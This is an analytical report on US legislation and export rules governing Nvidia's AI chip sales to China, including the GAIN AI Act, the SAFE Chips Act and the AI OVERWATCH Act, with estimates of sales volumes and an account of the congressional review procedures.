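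Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter. On November 17, Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

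Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000. That roughly agrees with the press reports, since the United States had approved 10 buyers and several of them had received about 10,000 chips each. The previous quarter's sales would add at most 36,000.

The press estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with these accounts. At the same price, that many chips would be worth $15 billion, several times Nvidia's reported sales to China in the two quarters combined. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

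### Which predictions held up

The events of 2025 and 2026 count most clearly against the expectation that American permission would restore Nvidia's position in China. The administration allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, but Beijing blocked most sales of both. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it remained "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center computing market, and that its absence was helping competitors build up their own customers and developers. This benefit to competitors is the core of Huang's argument, but by then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales.

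The sales added little to Nvidia's research budget either. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kress had said in August that the H200 shipments lowered the company's overall profit margin. She had also said that a supply shortage was limiting its growth, so Nvidia was not short of other customers.

Moolenaar's plan to keep China dependent on American chips has the same problem. Chinese companies wanted the chips, as he expected, but their government blocked most of the purchases.

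The objectors look closer to the truth about Huawei's output. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power even as Beijing restricted imports. In January, an Alibaba scientist had put China's chances of having the world's leading AI company within five years at 20% at most, and blamed the shortage of computing power. If Huawei had made several million 910Cs during the year, the shortage would probably have eased. This evidence is indirect and does not establish how many chips Huawei made, because demand may have grown even faster than supply.

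The objectors' main prediction, that the sales would greatly increase China's computing power, remains largely untested because the large shipments did not arrive. The small shipments mattered more to China than to Nvidia. If the company sold about 96,000 H200s in the quarter to October, they added about 21% to the Chinese production that Khawam's estimate implies for all of 2026. Kessler reasonably called the shipments "trivial" in July, since they came to 8% at most in the quarter then ending, but by October that description was out of date. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add another 133%.

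## The GAIN AI Act and its promise of first priority for US buyers

In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren based a bill on the idea that American buyers could get the chips that would otherwise add to China's computing power. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required companies to offer AI chips to Americans before selling them to China. It did not limit the number or power of the chips a company could sell. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment" to the defense bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

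In September, Banks and Warren submitted the GAIN AI Act as SA 3714, an amendment to the defense bill, which appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the House version, H.R. 5885, on October 31 (U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). Banks and Warren introduced the Senate bill, S. 3150, on November 6 with two more senators from each party (U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

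### What a seller would have had to certify

A company that wanted a license to sell advanced chips to China would have had to put a certification in its application. Under the September amendment, the company had to be able to confirm all of the following:

1. Once it decided to make the sale, it published a notice that Americans could see, giving the price, quantity and other terms.
2. It gave Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
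3. It gave any American who asked preference over the Chinese buyer.
4. It had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one.
5. It could not foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or reduce the production capacity that served Americans.
6. It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than it offered Americans.

If the certification was missing, BIS had to deny the license. If the company supplied it, BIS could still say no.

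The notice, waiting period and preference together give American buyers a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the chips before the seller may sell them to someone else. An American buyer could use it to take chips out of a particular sale. The backlog and capacity tests are much broader because they cover the seller's whole business, so a seller could fail them even if no American wanted the chips on offer.

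The amendment gave BIS 90 days to write the detailed rules and set up an online portal, where sellers would post planned sales and Americans would place requests. It also required BIS to let small requests add up to match a large order. A university that wants 50 chips cannot replace a Chinese customer that wants 100,000, but many such buyers together might.

### How the text changed

The Senate passed the September wording. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the provision as it stood in the defense bill after the October 9 vote. The summary includes the notice of terms, the portal and a definition of "country of concern" that relied on the Director of National Intelligence, none of which is in the two autumn bills.

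Banks announced changes to the bill two weeks after the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported him as saying that they had made it "stronger in a lot of ways" without altering its intent. S. 3150 was stronger in some respects but much looser in others.

| | SA 3714 (September) | S. 3150 (November) | H.R. 5885 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
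| Buyers that trigger the certification | Those in arms-embargoed countries, or in countries hosting such a country's military or spy bases | Those located in a listed country, or with headquarters or a parent company there | Same as S. 3150 |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 business days | 15 days |
| Price in the public notice | Required | Seller may keep it private | Left to BIS |
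| Meaning of "backlog" | Not defined | A documented American request that is late by normal commercial standards | Same as S. 3150 |
| How far ahead the seller must look | No limit | 12 months after export | 12 months after export |
| Chips not made or marketed for data centers | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Trusted US companies | No exemption | No license for their own sites in most countries | Same as S. 3150 |
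| Deadline for BIS's rules | 90 days | 90 days | 120 days |

The September amendment required a license for exports to most of the world, but it exempted three groups of countries that include most American allies. The certification applied only to embargoed countries and those hosting their bases. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) therefore incorrectly reported that the text would put American buyers ahead of allies such as Britain. In a September 9 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass slightly overstated the exemptions when they wrote that the bill placed no restrictions on partners and allies. Exports to a friendly country outside the three groups, such as Malaysia, would have needed a license, though suppliers would not have had to offer the chips to Americans first.

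The autumn bills dropped the worldwide license. They defined the countries of concern as those on existing lists in the export rules, plus Macau and Hong Kong. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a Brookings commentary, puts the total at about two dozen. The intelligence director no longer had a say in which countries were included.

Within those countries, the bills applied more broadly than the amendment had. They required a license for sales to any buyer whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, so a Chinese internet company could not avoid the certification by having a subsidiary buy chips for a data center in Malaysia. It could still rent chips from a Malaysian cloud company, since the cloud company would be the buyer.

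The two autumn bills differ in small ways. The House bill puts the backlog and capacity tests inside its definition of the right of first refusal, with the same effect. It also gives Americans preference only if they accept the terms offered. S. 3150 does not state that condition, and it lets the seller withhold prices, customer names and delivery dates from the public. An American company might have had to decide whether to ask for chips without knowing what the Chinese buyer was paying. The bill left BIS to decide how much information a seller must provide.

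### The line at 4,800

The September amendment opened with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that has no legal force. It said that the Commerce Department's policy should be to deny export licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also said the department should restrict exports of weaker chips to countries of concern while Americans were waiting for the same chips.

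Tom's Hardware read the first part, a statement of opinion, as a binding ban and reported that Nvidia would be unable to sell the H100 or anything better outside the United States. The statement names no country, which may explain the mistake. The binding sections contain no such ban. They apply the same certification to strong and weak chips, and a company that had satisfied its American customers could have applied to sell either kind to China.

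When Banks and Warren wrote the amendment, the 4,800 threshold made little difference because BIS already had a presumption of denial for chips that powerful. It would have mattered more after January 2026, when BIS began to consider H200 sales case by case, but by then the autumn bills had dropped the statement. Those bills use 4,800 only as one of the criteria for whether a chip is advanced enough to be covered.

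### The H20 and the H200 under the definition

A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of several tests. The table shows the results for the H20 and the H200, based on the specifications given earlier and a connection speed of 900 gigabytes per second for both.

| Test | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 (autumn bills only) | No (2,368) | Yes (15,840) |
| TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | No (TPP is 32 too low) | Yes |
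| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | No (density is 2.9) | Yes (density is 19.5) |
| Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second | Yes (4,000) | Yes (4,800) |
| Connection speed of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second | No (900) | No (900) |
| Memory bandwidth plus connection speed of at least 1,700 | Yes (4,900) | Yes (5,700) |

The H200 meets nearly every test in the bill, while the H20 is covered only because of its fast memory. The H20 also meets the combined test for memory and connection speed, but its memory speed alone would be enough.

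The bill would therefore have written into law the kind of limit that the government had imposed on Nvidia by letter in April 2025. Memory bandwidth was the one strength that made the H20 attractive. To avoid the limit while keeping the chip's connection speed, Nvidia would have had to cut that bandwidth to less than 800 gigabytes per second, a fifth of what the H20 has.

The September definition covered an integrated circuit "as defined" in an existing control category, 3A090, and then listed the tests. The H20 is below that category's thresholds, so Nvidia's lawyers might have argued that the definition excluded it. The argument is weak, because it would have made the memory test almost redundant. The autumn bills removed the doubt by covering chips in the category and, separately, any chip that meets the numerical tests.

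Those bills also let BIS add technical tests, after two years in the House version and three in the Senate version, but not remove those already in the statute. As chips improved, nearly every new data center chip would have been covered by the bills.

Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, objected that the act would restrict even chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, which he said posed no threat to national security. Whether the H20, one of those chips, poses a threat depends on what a buyer uses it for, but Howell was right that a seller had to meet the same certification conditions whether or not a chip was dangerous.

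### An order of 100,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 100,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company under S. 3150. It publishes a notice, and on the last day of the 15-business-day notice period, an American cloud company asks for 30,000 of the chips and a group of startups and universities asks for 5,000 more. They then have another 15 business days to take "material steps" toward buying, such as signing a contract. All of them do, so after six weeks Nvidia sells 35,000 chips to the Americans and applies for a license to send the other 65,000 to China.

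If US buyers had asked for 120,000 chips, none would have been left for China, and Nvidia would have chosen which US buyers received fewer than they wanted. The bill expressly barred BIS from making that choice. This weakens one of the supporters' arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that backlogs push smaller American buyers to the back of the queue, but the bill only moved Chinese buyers behind American ones, so a startup could still have had to wait behind Microsoft.

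The provisions described so far give Americans priority and let China buy the chips they do not want, but the backlog test can block an entire sale to China over one small, late American order. S. 3150 defines a backlog as "a request" from an American that the seller has not filled, or will not be able to fill, within normal delivery times, and it sets no minimum size. If a laboratory in Ohio ordered eight H200s directly from Nvidia in the spring and delivery is two months late, Nvidia has a backlog and cannot honestly certify otherwise. BIS must then deny the license for all 65,000 chips.

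Nvidia could have solved that problem in a day by sending the laboratory eight chips from the Chinese order. A late order for a different chip would have been harder to resolve, because the test also covers any "comparable" product that uses a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply. The H200 shares a scarce type of memory with some Blackwell chips, as Moolenaar pointed out in January 2026. If BIS had treated the two as comparable, Nvidia would have had to fill every late Blackwell order first, even if it had spare H200s.

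Whether there is a backlog depends on what delivery time counts as "commercially standard". In late 2024, according to the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about 12 months ahead. If a year's wait is standard, an American who ordered six months ago is not part of a backlog, but if the standard is three months, almost everyone is. Brookings warned that a cautious company could still disagree with regulators who took a more aggressive view of normal delivery times. A BIS that wanted the sales to go ahead could also have taken a relaxed view and found no backlog. The September amendment did not define the term, so BIS would have had even more discretion.

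The seller also had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee a backlog in the following 12 months, and the bill counted the company's statements to investors as evidence. The bill required BIS to set penalties for misrepresentation. On a call with investors in August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." After a statement like that, Nvidia would take a legal risk by certifying that a large sale abroad would cause no shortage at home.

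One weakness of the bill favored buyers who wanted to block a sale. S. 3150 required BIS to decide when a seller could ignore an American request made in bad faith, but only for requests under the right of first refusal, not for those that made up a backlog. An American rival could perhaps have created a backlog by placing an order it knew Nvidia could not fill in time.

The backlog test had gaps that favored sellers. It applied only to requests that the license applicant itself had received. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and small buyers usually order from those companies or rent from a cloud provider, so their delays might never have counted against Nvidia. A server maker with no American customers could also have applied for the license itself and truthfully reported no backlog, although the test for lost production capacity would still have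 applied. BIS might have closed these gaps in its regulations.

### Whether American buyers were short of chips

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the bill, arguing that the world has too few advanced chips, so every one sold abroad is one that the United States cannot use (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). His group's letter explained why this might apply even to a chip that no American wants. New H20s need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Nvidia's best chips need both too, and some analysts expected packaging to stay scarce through 2028.

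Nvidia denied all of this. The company said in a public statement, which Tom's Hardware reported, that selling the H20 "has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products". A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world."

Nvidia's claim that selling chips to China does not reduce supply for other customers is easiest to believe for the H20s it had already built when the April 2025 ban took effect. The memory and packaging for those chips had already been used, and American buyers had better options. For newly made chips, the claim holds only if Nvidia had spare capacity.

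If it did not, the loss to Americans could exceed the gain to China. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 has 288. If memory were the only scarce part, an order of 100,000 H200s would use up enough of it for about 49,000 B300s:

100,000 × 141 ÷ 288 = about 49,000

Each B300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so American buyers would lose the equivalent of about 122,000 H200s. This is close to a worst case, since Nvidia would also need enough processors and packaging to turn the freed memory into B300s.

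Huang's "sold out" remark is weaker evidence of a shortage than the bill's supporters suggested. He may have meant that cloud companies had rented out all the H100s and H200s they owned, in which case Nvidia could still have filled new orders. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had said a month earlier that he saw no shortage, and CSIS cited him in arguing that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist".

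Brookings argued that electricity was a tighter limit than chip supply, and quoted executives at two of the largest chip buyers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had said on October 29 that in recent years the company had not really been short of processors: "We were short the space or the power." Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said the next day that the bottleneck might be power. A company without the space or power to run more chips loses nothing when Nvidia sells them to China. But Jassy added that the bottleneck "may move to chips" at some point.

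The GAIN AI Act's objectors were mostly right about chip supply in the summer of 2025, but its supporters were right about the following year. By August 2026, a supply shortage was limiting Nvidia's growth.

Sales to China did not necessarily cause the shortage. Even in the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Selling those chips to other customers instead would have increased their supply only slightly, and not all of those customers were American. The 600,000 unused H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong would be stronger evidence for the Act's supporters, though that figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. By the same calculation, their memory could have gone into about 294,000 B300s.

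Sales on the scale that BIS permitted would have had a larger effect. If sales had reached the volume cap in its January 2026 rule, China would have received one of every three H200s sold in the United States and China. But Beijing kept most of the chips out, so Carson's argument applies better to the sales that US policy allowed than to those that took place.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also cited reports that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's best chips had been smuggled into China in three months. These reports support the claim that Chinese buyers compete for the same hardware as US buyers. However, the bill would not have addressed smuggling, because it relied on export licenses, which smugglers do not apply for.

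The letter also had an answer for those who denied that there was a shortage. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily fill American orders and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it almost nothing. This argument counters the claim that the right of first refusal would block many sales. It is a weaker defense of the backlog test, because deliveries run late even without a general shortage. Brookings noted that a chip company relies on other companies' factories and can fall behind for reasons it does not control.

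### What the cloud companies stood to gain

The bill divided the technology industry. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it and Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) reported that Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill. Anthropic also backed it. Meta, Google and Trump had taken no position by mid-November.

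Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would give it priority for chips, two weeks after its finance chief said the company was short of power, not chips. It may have expected the shortage to shift from power to chips, or it may have wanted competing Chinese cloud companies to have fewer chips. The autumn bills also contained a benefit unrelated to chip supply.

Under both bills, a "trusted United States person" could ship chips to most of the world without the usual licenses, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have had to protect its chips against theft and diversion, and either undergo an annual audit or attest that it complied. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company, and at least half of its computing power had to stay in the United States. An American cloud company could thus have built data centers across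 Asia and the Middle East with much less paperwork. According to the financial news site investingLive (2025), which gave no source, the cloud and AI companies that backed the bill especially liked this clause.

The exemption loosened controls in a bill meant to tighten them. The company had to keep control of the chips, but neither bill limited who could rent them. A Chinese developer might have rented them from a trusted American company's data center abroad, unless other rules or BIS's standards for trusted companies prevented it. By 2026 Moolenaar's committee wanted to end such access altogether.

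S. 3150 also suited large technology companies because its certification did not apply to chips that a company designed and made only for its own use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips for their own data centers.

The supporters had other reasons to want the bill, so their support is poor evidence of a shortage, though they may still have been right about it. Nvidia's opposition is equally poor evidence against one. Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft, which both backed the bill, were among its donors, but its commentary opposed the bill.

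### The objections to the method

Even someone who thinks Americans should come first could object to the bill's method. Brookings argued that a right of first refusal damages any negotiation it applies to. A Chinese company that has spent weeks agreeing on a price knows that an American buyer can still take the chips, so it will offer less or buy from someone who can promise delivery. Foreign competitors would also have learned from the seller's public notice what price they had to beat.

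The point about competitors is a good objection to the September amendment, which required the price to be public. It is a much weaker objection to S. 3150, the bill Brookings was discussing, which let sellers keep prices and customers private. The point about negotiations applies to both texts but would matter less in a shortage. If Chinese companies offered less than Americans would pay, Americans would buy the chips and Nvidia would lose little. The bill would have hurt Nvidia's prices most when Americans did not want the chips, because Chinese buyers would then have had little reason to fear losing them.

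Nvidia compared the bill to the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which it said rested on "doomer science fiction". CSIS made the same comparison and noted that the rule was meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production for domestic users. The September amendment resembled the rule in requiring licenses for much of the world, but the autumn bills limited the license requirement to countries of concern and freed trusted companies from licenses elsewhere. A spokesperson's complaint, reported by Gizmodo, that the bill would affect "any industry that uses mainstream computing chips" also fits the September text better, because the later versions exempted chips not for data centers.

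CSIS also called the bill protectionist. Howell argued that if the H20 is safe enough to sell to China, blocking a sale because an American wants the chip serves no security purpose and merely rations goods in favor of domestic customers. Supporters could reply that the number of AI chips each country has is itself a security matter, but that argument supports a cap on sales better than it supports this bill. The GAIN AI Act would have restricted China's access only while Americans lacked enough chips. Once factories caught up with American demand, it would no longer have held back even the H200, however far ahead of China's own chips it was. Moolenaar's proposed threshold depended on what China could make itself, so it would have kept restricting sales after a shortage ended.

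The bill would have delayed a sale to China by about six weeks if an American asked for the chips at the last moment, or about five under the shorter notice period in the House bill. If no American wanted them, the delay was two or three weeks. These are modest delays for an order worth billions of dollars, and BIS's own review would often take longer. CSIS warned that paperwork could also slow deliveries to Americans. The bill required no license for a sale within the United States, so this would happen only if companies held chips back while waiting for an answer about China.

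### A priority rule or a ban

Banks said the measure put Americans first and that companies could not export chips to China "if there is a backlog or demand for those chips in the United States", Washington Technology reported. The right of first refusal does put Americans first, but a rule against exporting while there is any American demand would be close to a ban, because there is nearly always some.

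Read strictly, S. 3150 would have effectively banned sales of most new chips to China in the market of 2026. Nvidia had late orders and scarce memory, and its executives were telling investors about the shortage, so it could hardly have certified that it had no American backlog and foresaw none. The same text would have been mild in a year of plentiful supply. It also would have done little to stop Nvidia from selling old stock of a chip like the H20, provided that BIS did not count late orders for newer chips against it.

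Later events give some idea of how strictly BIS would have interpreted the bill. After Congress left it out of the defense act in December 2025, BIS included a related condition on delays to American orders in its January rule for the H200. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said that the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* had reported that officials doubted a law was necessary because the Commerce Department already had the power to act, and the rule supports their view. But the rule gives Americans no right to step in and buy the chips, and BIS can drop the condition at any time.

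BIS approved nearly 580,000 H200s for China despite the condition, in a year when Nvidia said it could not make enough chips. S. 3150 would have made such approvals harder to defend, because it defined a backlog and counted a company's statements to investors against the company. BIS officials would still have decided which chips were comparable and how long an American customer could normally expect to wait.

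## Bills to ban the sales or give Congress a review

In December 2025, as the GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defense bill, opponents of the chip sales proposed two other bills. The SAFE Chips Act would ban exports to China of data center chips better than the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department show Congress each proposed license for a chip like the H200 and wait 30 days before issuing it. Later versions would also ban stronger chips.

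### A ban that starts just above the H20

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act on December 4 with two more senators from each party. The bill (U.S. Congress, *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, 2025) requires a license for advanced chips going to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. It orders the commerce secretary to deny every application. The bill has no waiver, but it exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

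The bill's limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density come from the existing export rules. Like the GAIN AI Act, it adds limits on memory bandwidth and connection speed, but two of its numbers are very different from that act's.

| Measure (gigabytes per second) | GAIN AI Act limit | SAFE Chips Act limit | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,100 | 4,000 |
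| Connection speed | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 |
| The two combined | 1,700 | 5,000 | 4,900 |

The H20 is just under every numerical limit in the SAFE Chips Act, and the sponsors almost certainly intended that. They accepted the July decision to sell the H20 and tried to stop sales of anything better. But the bill also covers chips "substantially similar" to those already controlled, and a strict commerce secretary might stretch that clause to include the H20.

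*Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, describes the bill as writing the administration's current limits into law. That description became outdated four days later, when Trump approved H200 sales to China, which the bill would have blocked.

Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) reported that the bill would halt licenses for at least 30 months. The ban has no end date, but the secretary could change its technical limits after 30 months if a committee of several departments approved by majority vote and he first briefed Congress on how the change would affect China's AI companies and military. He could then reopen sales without a new law. If Congress had passed the bill in the month it was introduced, he could have reopened sales in June 2028 at the earliest, about seven months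 before the end of Trump's term.

The bill has no clause canceling existing licenses. In December 2025 this did not matter for the H200, because BIS had not yet granted any licenses for it. A ban passed in November 2026 would have left BIS's approvals for nearly 580,000 chips in force.

BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists ten sponsors, five from each party, and records no action after the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, introduced a House ban, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), on December 18. It also covered the H200 but would have expired after five years. BillTrack50 lists 16 sponsors, all Democrats.

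### From notice to a partial ban

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on the same day as Meeks's bill. John Moolenaar was one of the act's six original cosponsors. Unlike Moolenaar, Mast could schedule a committee vote on it. He said Congress should oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025).

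The December text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), relied on congressional notice and review. It used the GAIN AI Act's low limit on memory bandwidth, so it covered the H20 as well as the H200, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported. It did not permanently ban any chip, so BIS could have licensed even Blackwell after notifying Congress.

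The version that Mast's committee approved on January 21, 2026 was stricter. According to Khawam, Congress would still review sales of chips like the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but BIS would have to deny every license for a "restricted" chip.

The bill could restrict a chip for being more powerful than the H200, as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips are. The Senate companion, which Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren led in April 2026, sets this threshold at a total processing performance of 21,000 (U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*). The Bureau of Industry and Security had used the same ceiling in its H200 rule.

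A weaker chip was also restricted if its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026 and it met the lower limits on processing performance or density. This restriction was meant to stop Nvidia from designing one new chip after another for the Chinese market. BIS would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 5,000, even though it could license the H200, which is three times as fast. Khawam thought that companies would no longer be able to design chips around the rules, but the test for new chips leaves out memory bandwidth. A company could still do what Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with the same slow processor and even faster memory would face only a review.

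The committee version would also have canceled every existing license for covered chips going to countries of concern. BIS would then have had to deny new applications until 14 days after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping the U.S. lead over China. Neither the December text nor the Senate companion sets a deadline for its version of the strategy. An administration that wanted to allow sales could therefore have shortened the freeze by submitting the strategy quickly.

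Writing the strategy would have been awkward for the administration. Both of those texts require it to determine whether China would slow its own chip development if it could buy American chips, as defenders of the sales hoped. They also require an estimate of China's chip production, for which officials had already given widely different figures.

The bill barred BIS from changing its technical limits for 24 months after the administration delivered the strategy, up from 18 months in the December text. Any later change required approval from several agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security. Khawam calculated that the freeze would cover most of Trump's second term. If the administration delivered the strategy after January 20, 2027, the freeze would outlast his presidency.

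### One H200 license under the bill

If the committee version became law while Nvidia held a license to send 50,000 H200s to Tencent, the license would end that day. Nvidia could apply again, but BIS would have to refuse until the freeze was over.

BIS then reviews the new application case by case. If it wants to approve the sale, it sends House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking a file with the number of chips, the buyer and the license conditions. The December text also requires BIS to certify three things:

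- It has verifiable and enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and will not do so.
- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips for Americans, and there is enough of the main parts, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand.
- The sale will not reduce the American lead over China in total computing power.

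Read literally, these conditions would block almost any H200 sale. The Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, chip supply was short in 2026, and every chip sent to China narrows the American lead a little. But the head of BIS, in coordination with other agencies, certifies that the conditions are met, and in this example BIS already wants the sale. Congress's own review is the bill's only outside check on the certification. BIS's January rule already relied on certifications by exporters. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam quotes, thought those faced "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China.

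The two committees have 30 days to review a sale after the file arrives, or 60 during the summer recess. To stop the sale, Congress must enact a joint resolution of disapproval in that time. The December text gives the resolution the Senate's fast procedure for arms sales. If a committee has not acted after about ten days, a senator can ask the full chamber to take up the resolution, and limits on debate prevent a filibuster. The House procedure is weaker because the resolution gets priority only after the Foreign Affairs Committee approves it.

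If both chambers pass the resolution by simple majorities and send it to the president on day 18, he will probably veto it, because his own Commerce Department proposed the sale. The Constitution gives him ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, so he can wait until about day 30. Both chambers then have to override the veto almost immediately. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In that case, either 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto.

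If the resolution reaches the president much later than day 18, he can let the 30 days run out. Congress could still pass a law revoking the license after that, but Nvidia might already have shipped the chips. Opponents would need a two-thirds majority unless the president chose not to defend his own department's decision.

The Senate companion keeps the 30-day wait but omits the joint resolution. Congress could still pass a law against a sale at any time, but senators would lose the resolution's fast procedure, which is their best chance of getting a vote before the license is issued.

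### Why Congress cannot use a simpler veto

Congress could block chip sales much more easily if one chamber could cancel a license by majority vote, or if both could do so without the president. Congress once put such provisions, called legislative vetoes, into nearly 200 laws, but the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service had suspended his deportation. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such a decision, and the House did so without a vote in the Senate or the president's signature. The Supreme Court held that the House's action was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. The same reasoning would apply if one chamber canceled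 an export license that the law allows BIS to grant.

In 1976, the arms sales law that Mast copied gave Congress the power to block a sale by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president never receives. After *Chadha*, Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Blocking a sale that the president wanted then took a two-thirds vote in each chamber, rather than a simple majority, to override his veto. Khawam notes that courts have never struck down the joint resolution procedure.

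Opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act objected that it interfered with the president's power over foreign affairs. This objection is weak, because BIS's power to license exports comes from Congress. Congress has also banned exports itself. The Arms Export Control Act forbids sending munitions to governments that sponsor terrorism, unless the president finds the sale essential to national security and notifies Congress.

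### What fifty years of arms sales show

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to disapprove arms sales since the 1970s, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when both chambers voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution but responded to the opposition by removing the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile, from the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

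The figure of 300 failures therefore understates Congress's influence. It also leaves out sales that a president never proposed because he expected Congress to oppose them, and nobody can count those.

Congress has most of its influence before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a planned arms sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the notice. Staff ask who will use the weapons and why, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can place a hold on the sale. A hold has no legal force, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that the department "generally will not formally notify" a sale while one is in place. The committee and the department usually settle the matter by negotiation.

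Khawam thinks presidents put up with this because it spares them public fights that could offend the buyer, and because a president who ignores Congress may provoke a stricter law. Trump took that risk in 2019, when he used the arms law's emergency clause to skip the review of sales to Saudi Arabia, and members of both parties threatened to repeal the clause. In February 2025 his administration also overrode a committee hold on $8 billion in arms for Israel. Congress could respond only with a resolution of disapproval.

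The AI OVERWATCH Act does not include informal holds, and Khawam doubts that they would develop on their own, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. The views of the committee leaders who would place the holds make this even less likely. On arms sales, committee leaders usually have specific concerns that the State Department can try to settle. But Mast, Meeks and Warren, three of the four leaders who would receive the chip notices, opposed H200 sales to China altogether. If they placed a hold on every license, the administration would have nothing to negotiate and a strong reason to ignore the holds.

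Congress also could not hold floor debates on most of the chip licenses because there would be too many, although a few very large ones might get attention. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year after it opened case-by-case review for the H200, while members have introduced an average of about six arms sale resolutions a year.

### A ban or a review

Either a ban or a review would have to become law over the president's likely opposition. Once a review was in place, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers each time they wanted to stop a license. A ban would instead make the sale illegal unless Congress voted to allow it, so the president would have to find majorities for a new law. The ban would be consistent with *Chadha* because it would itself be a law that went to the president.

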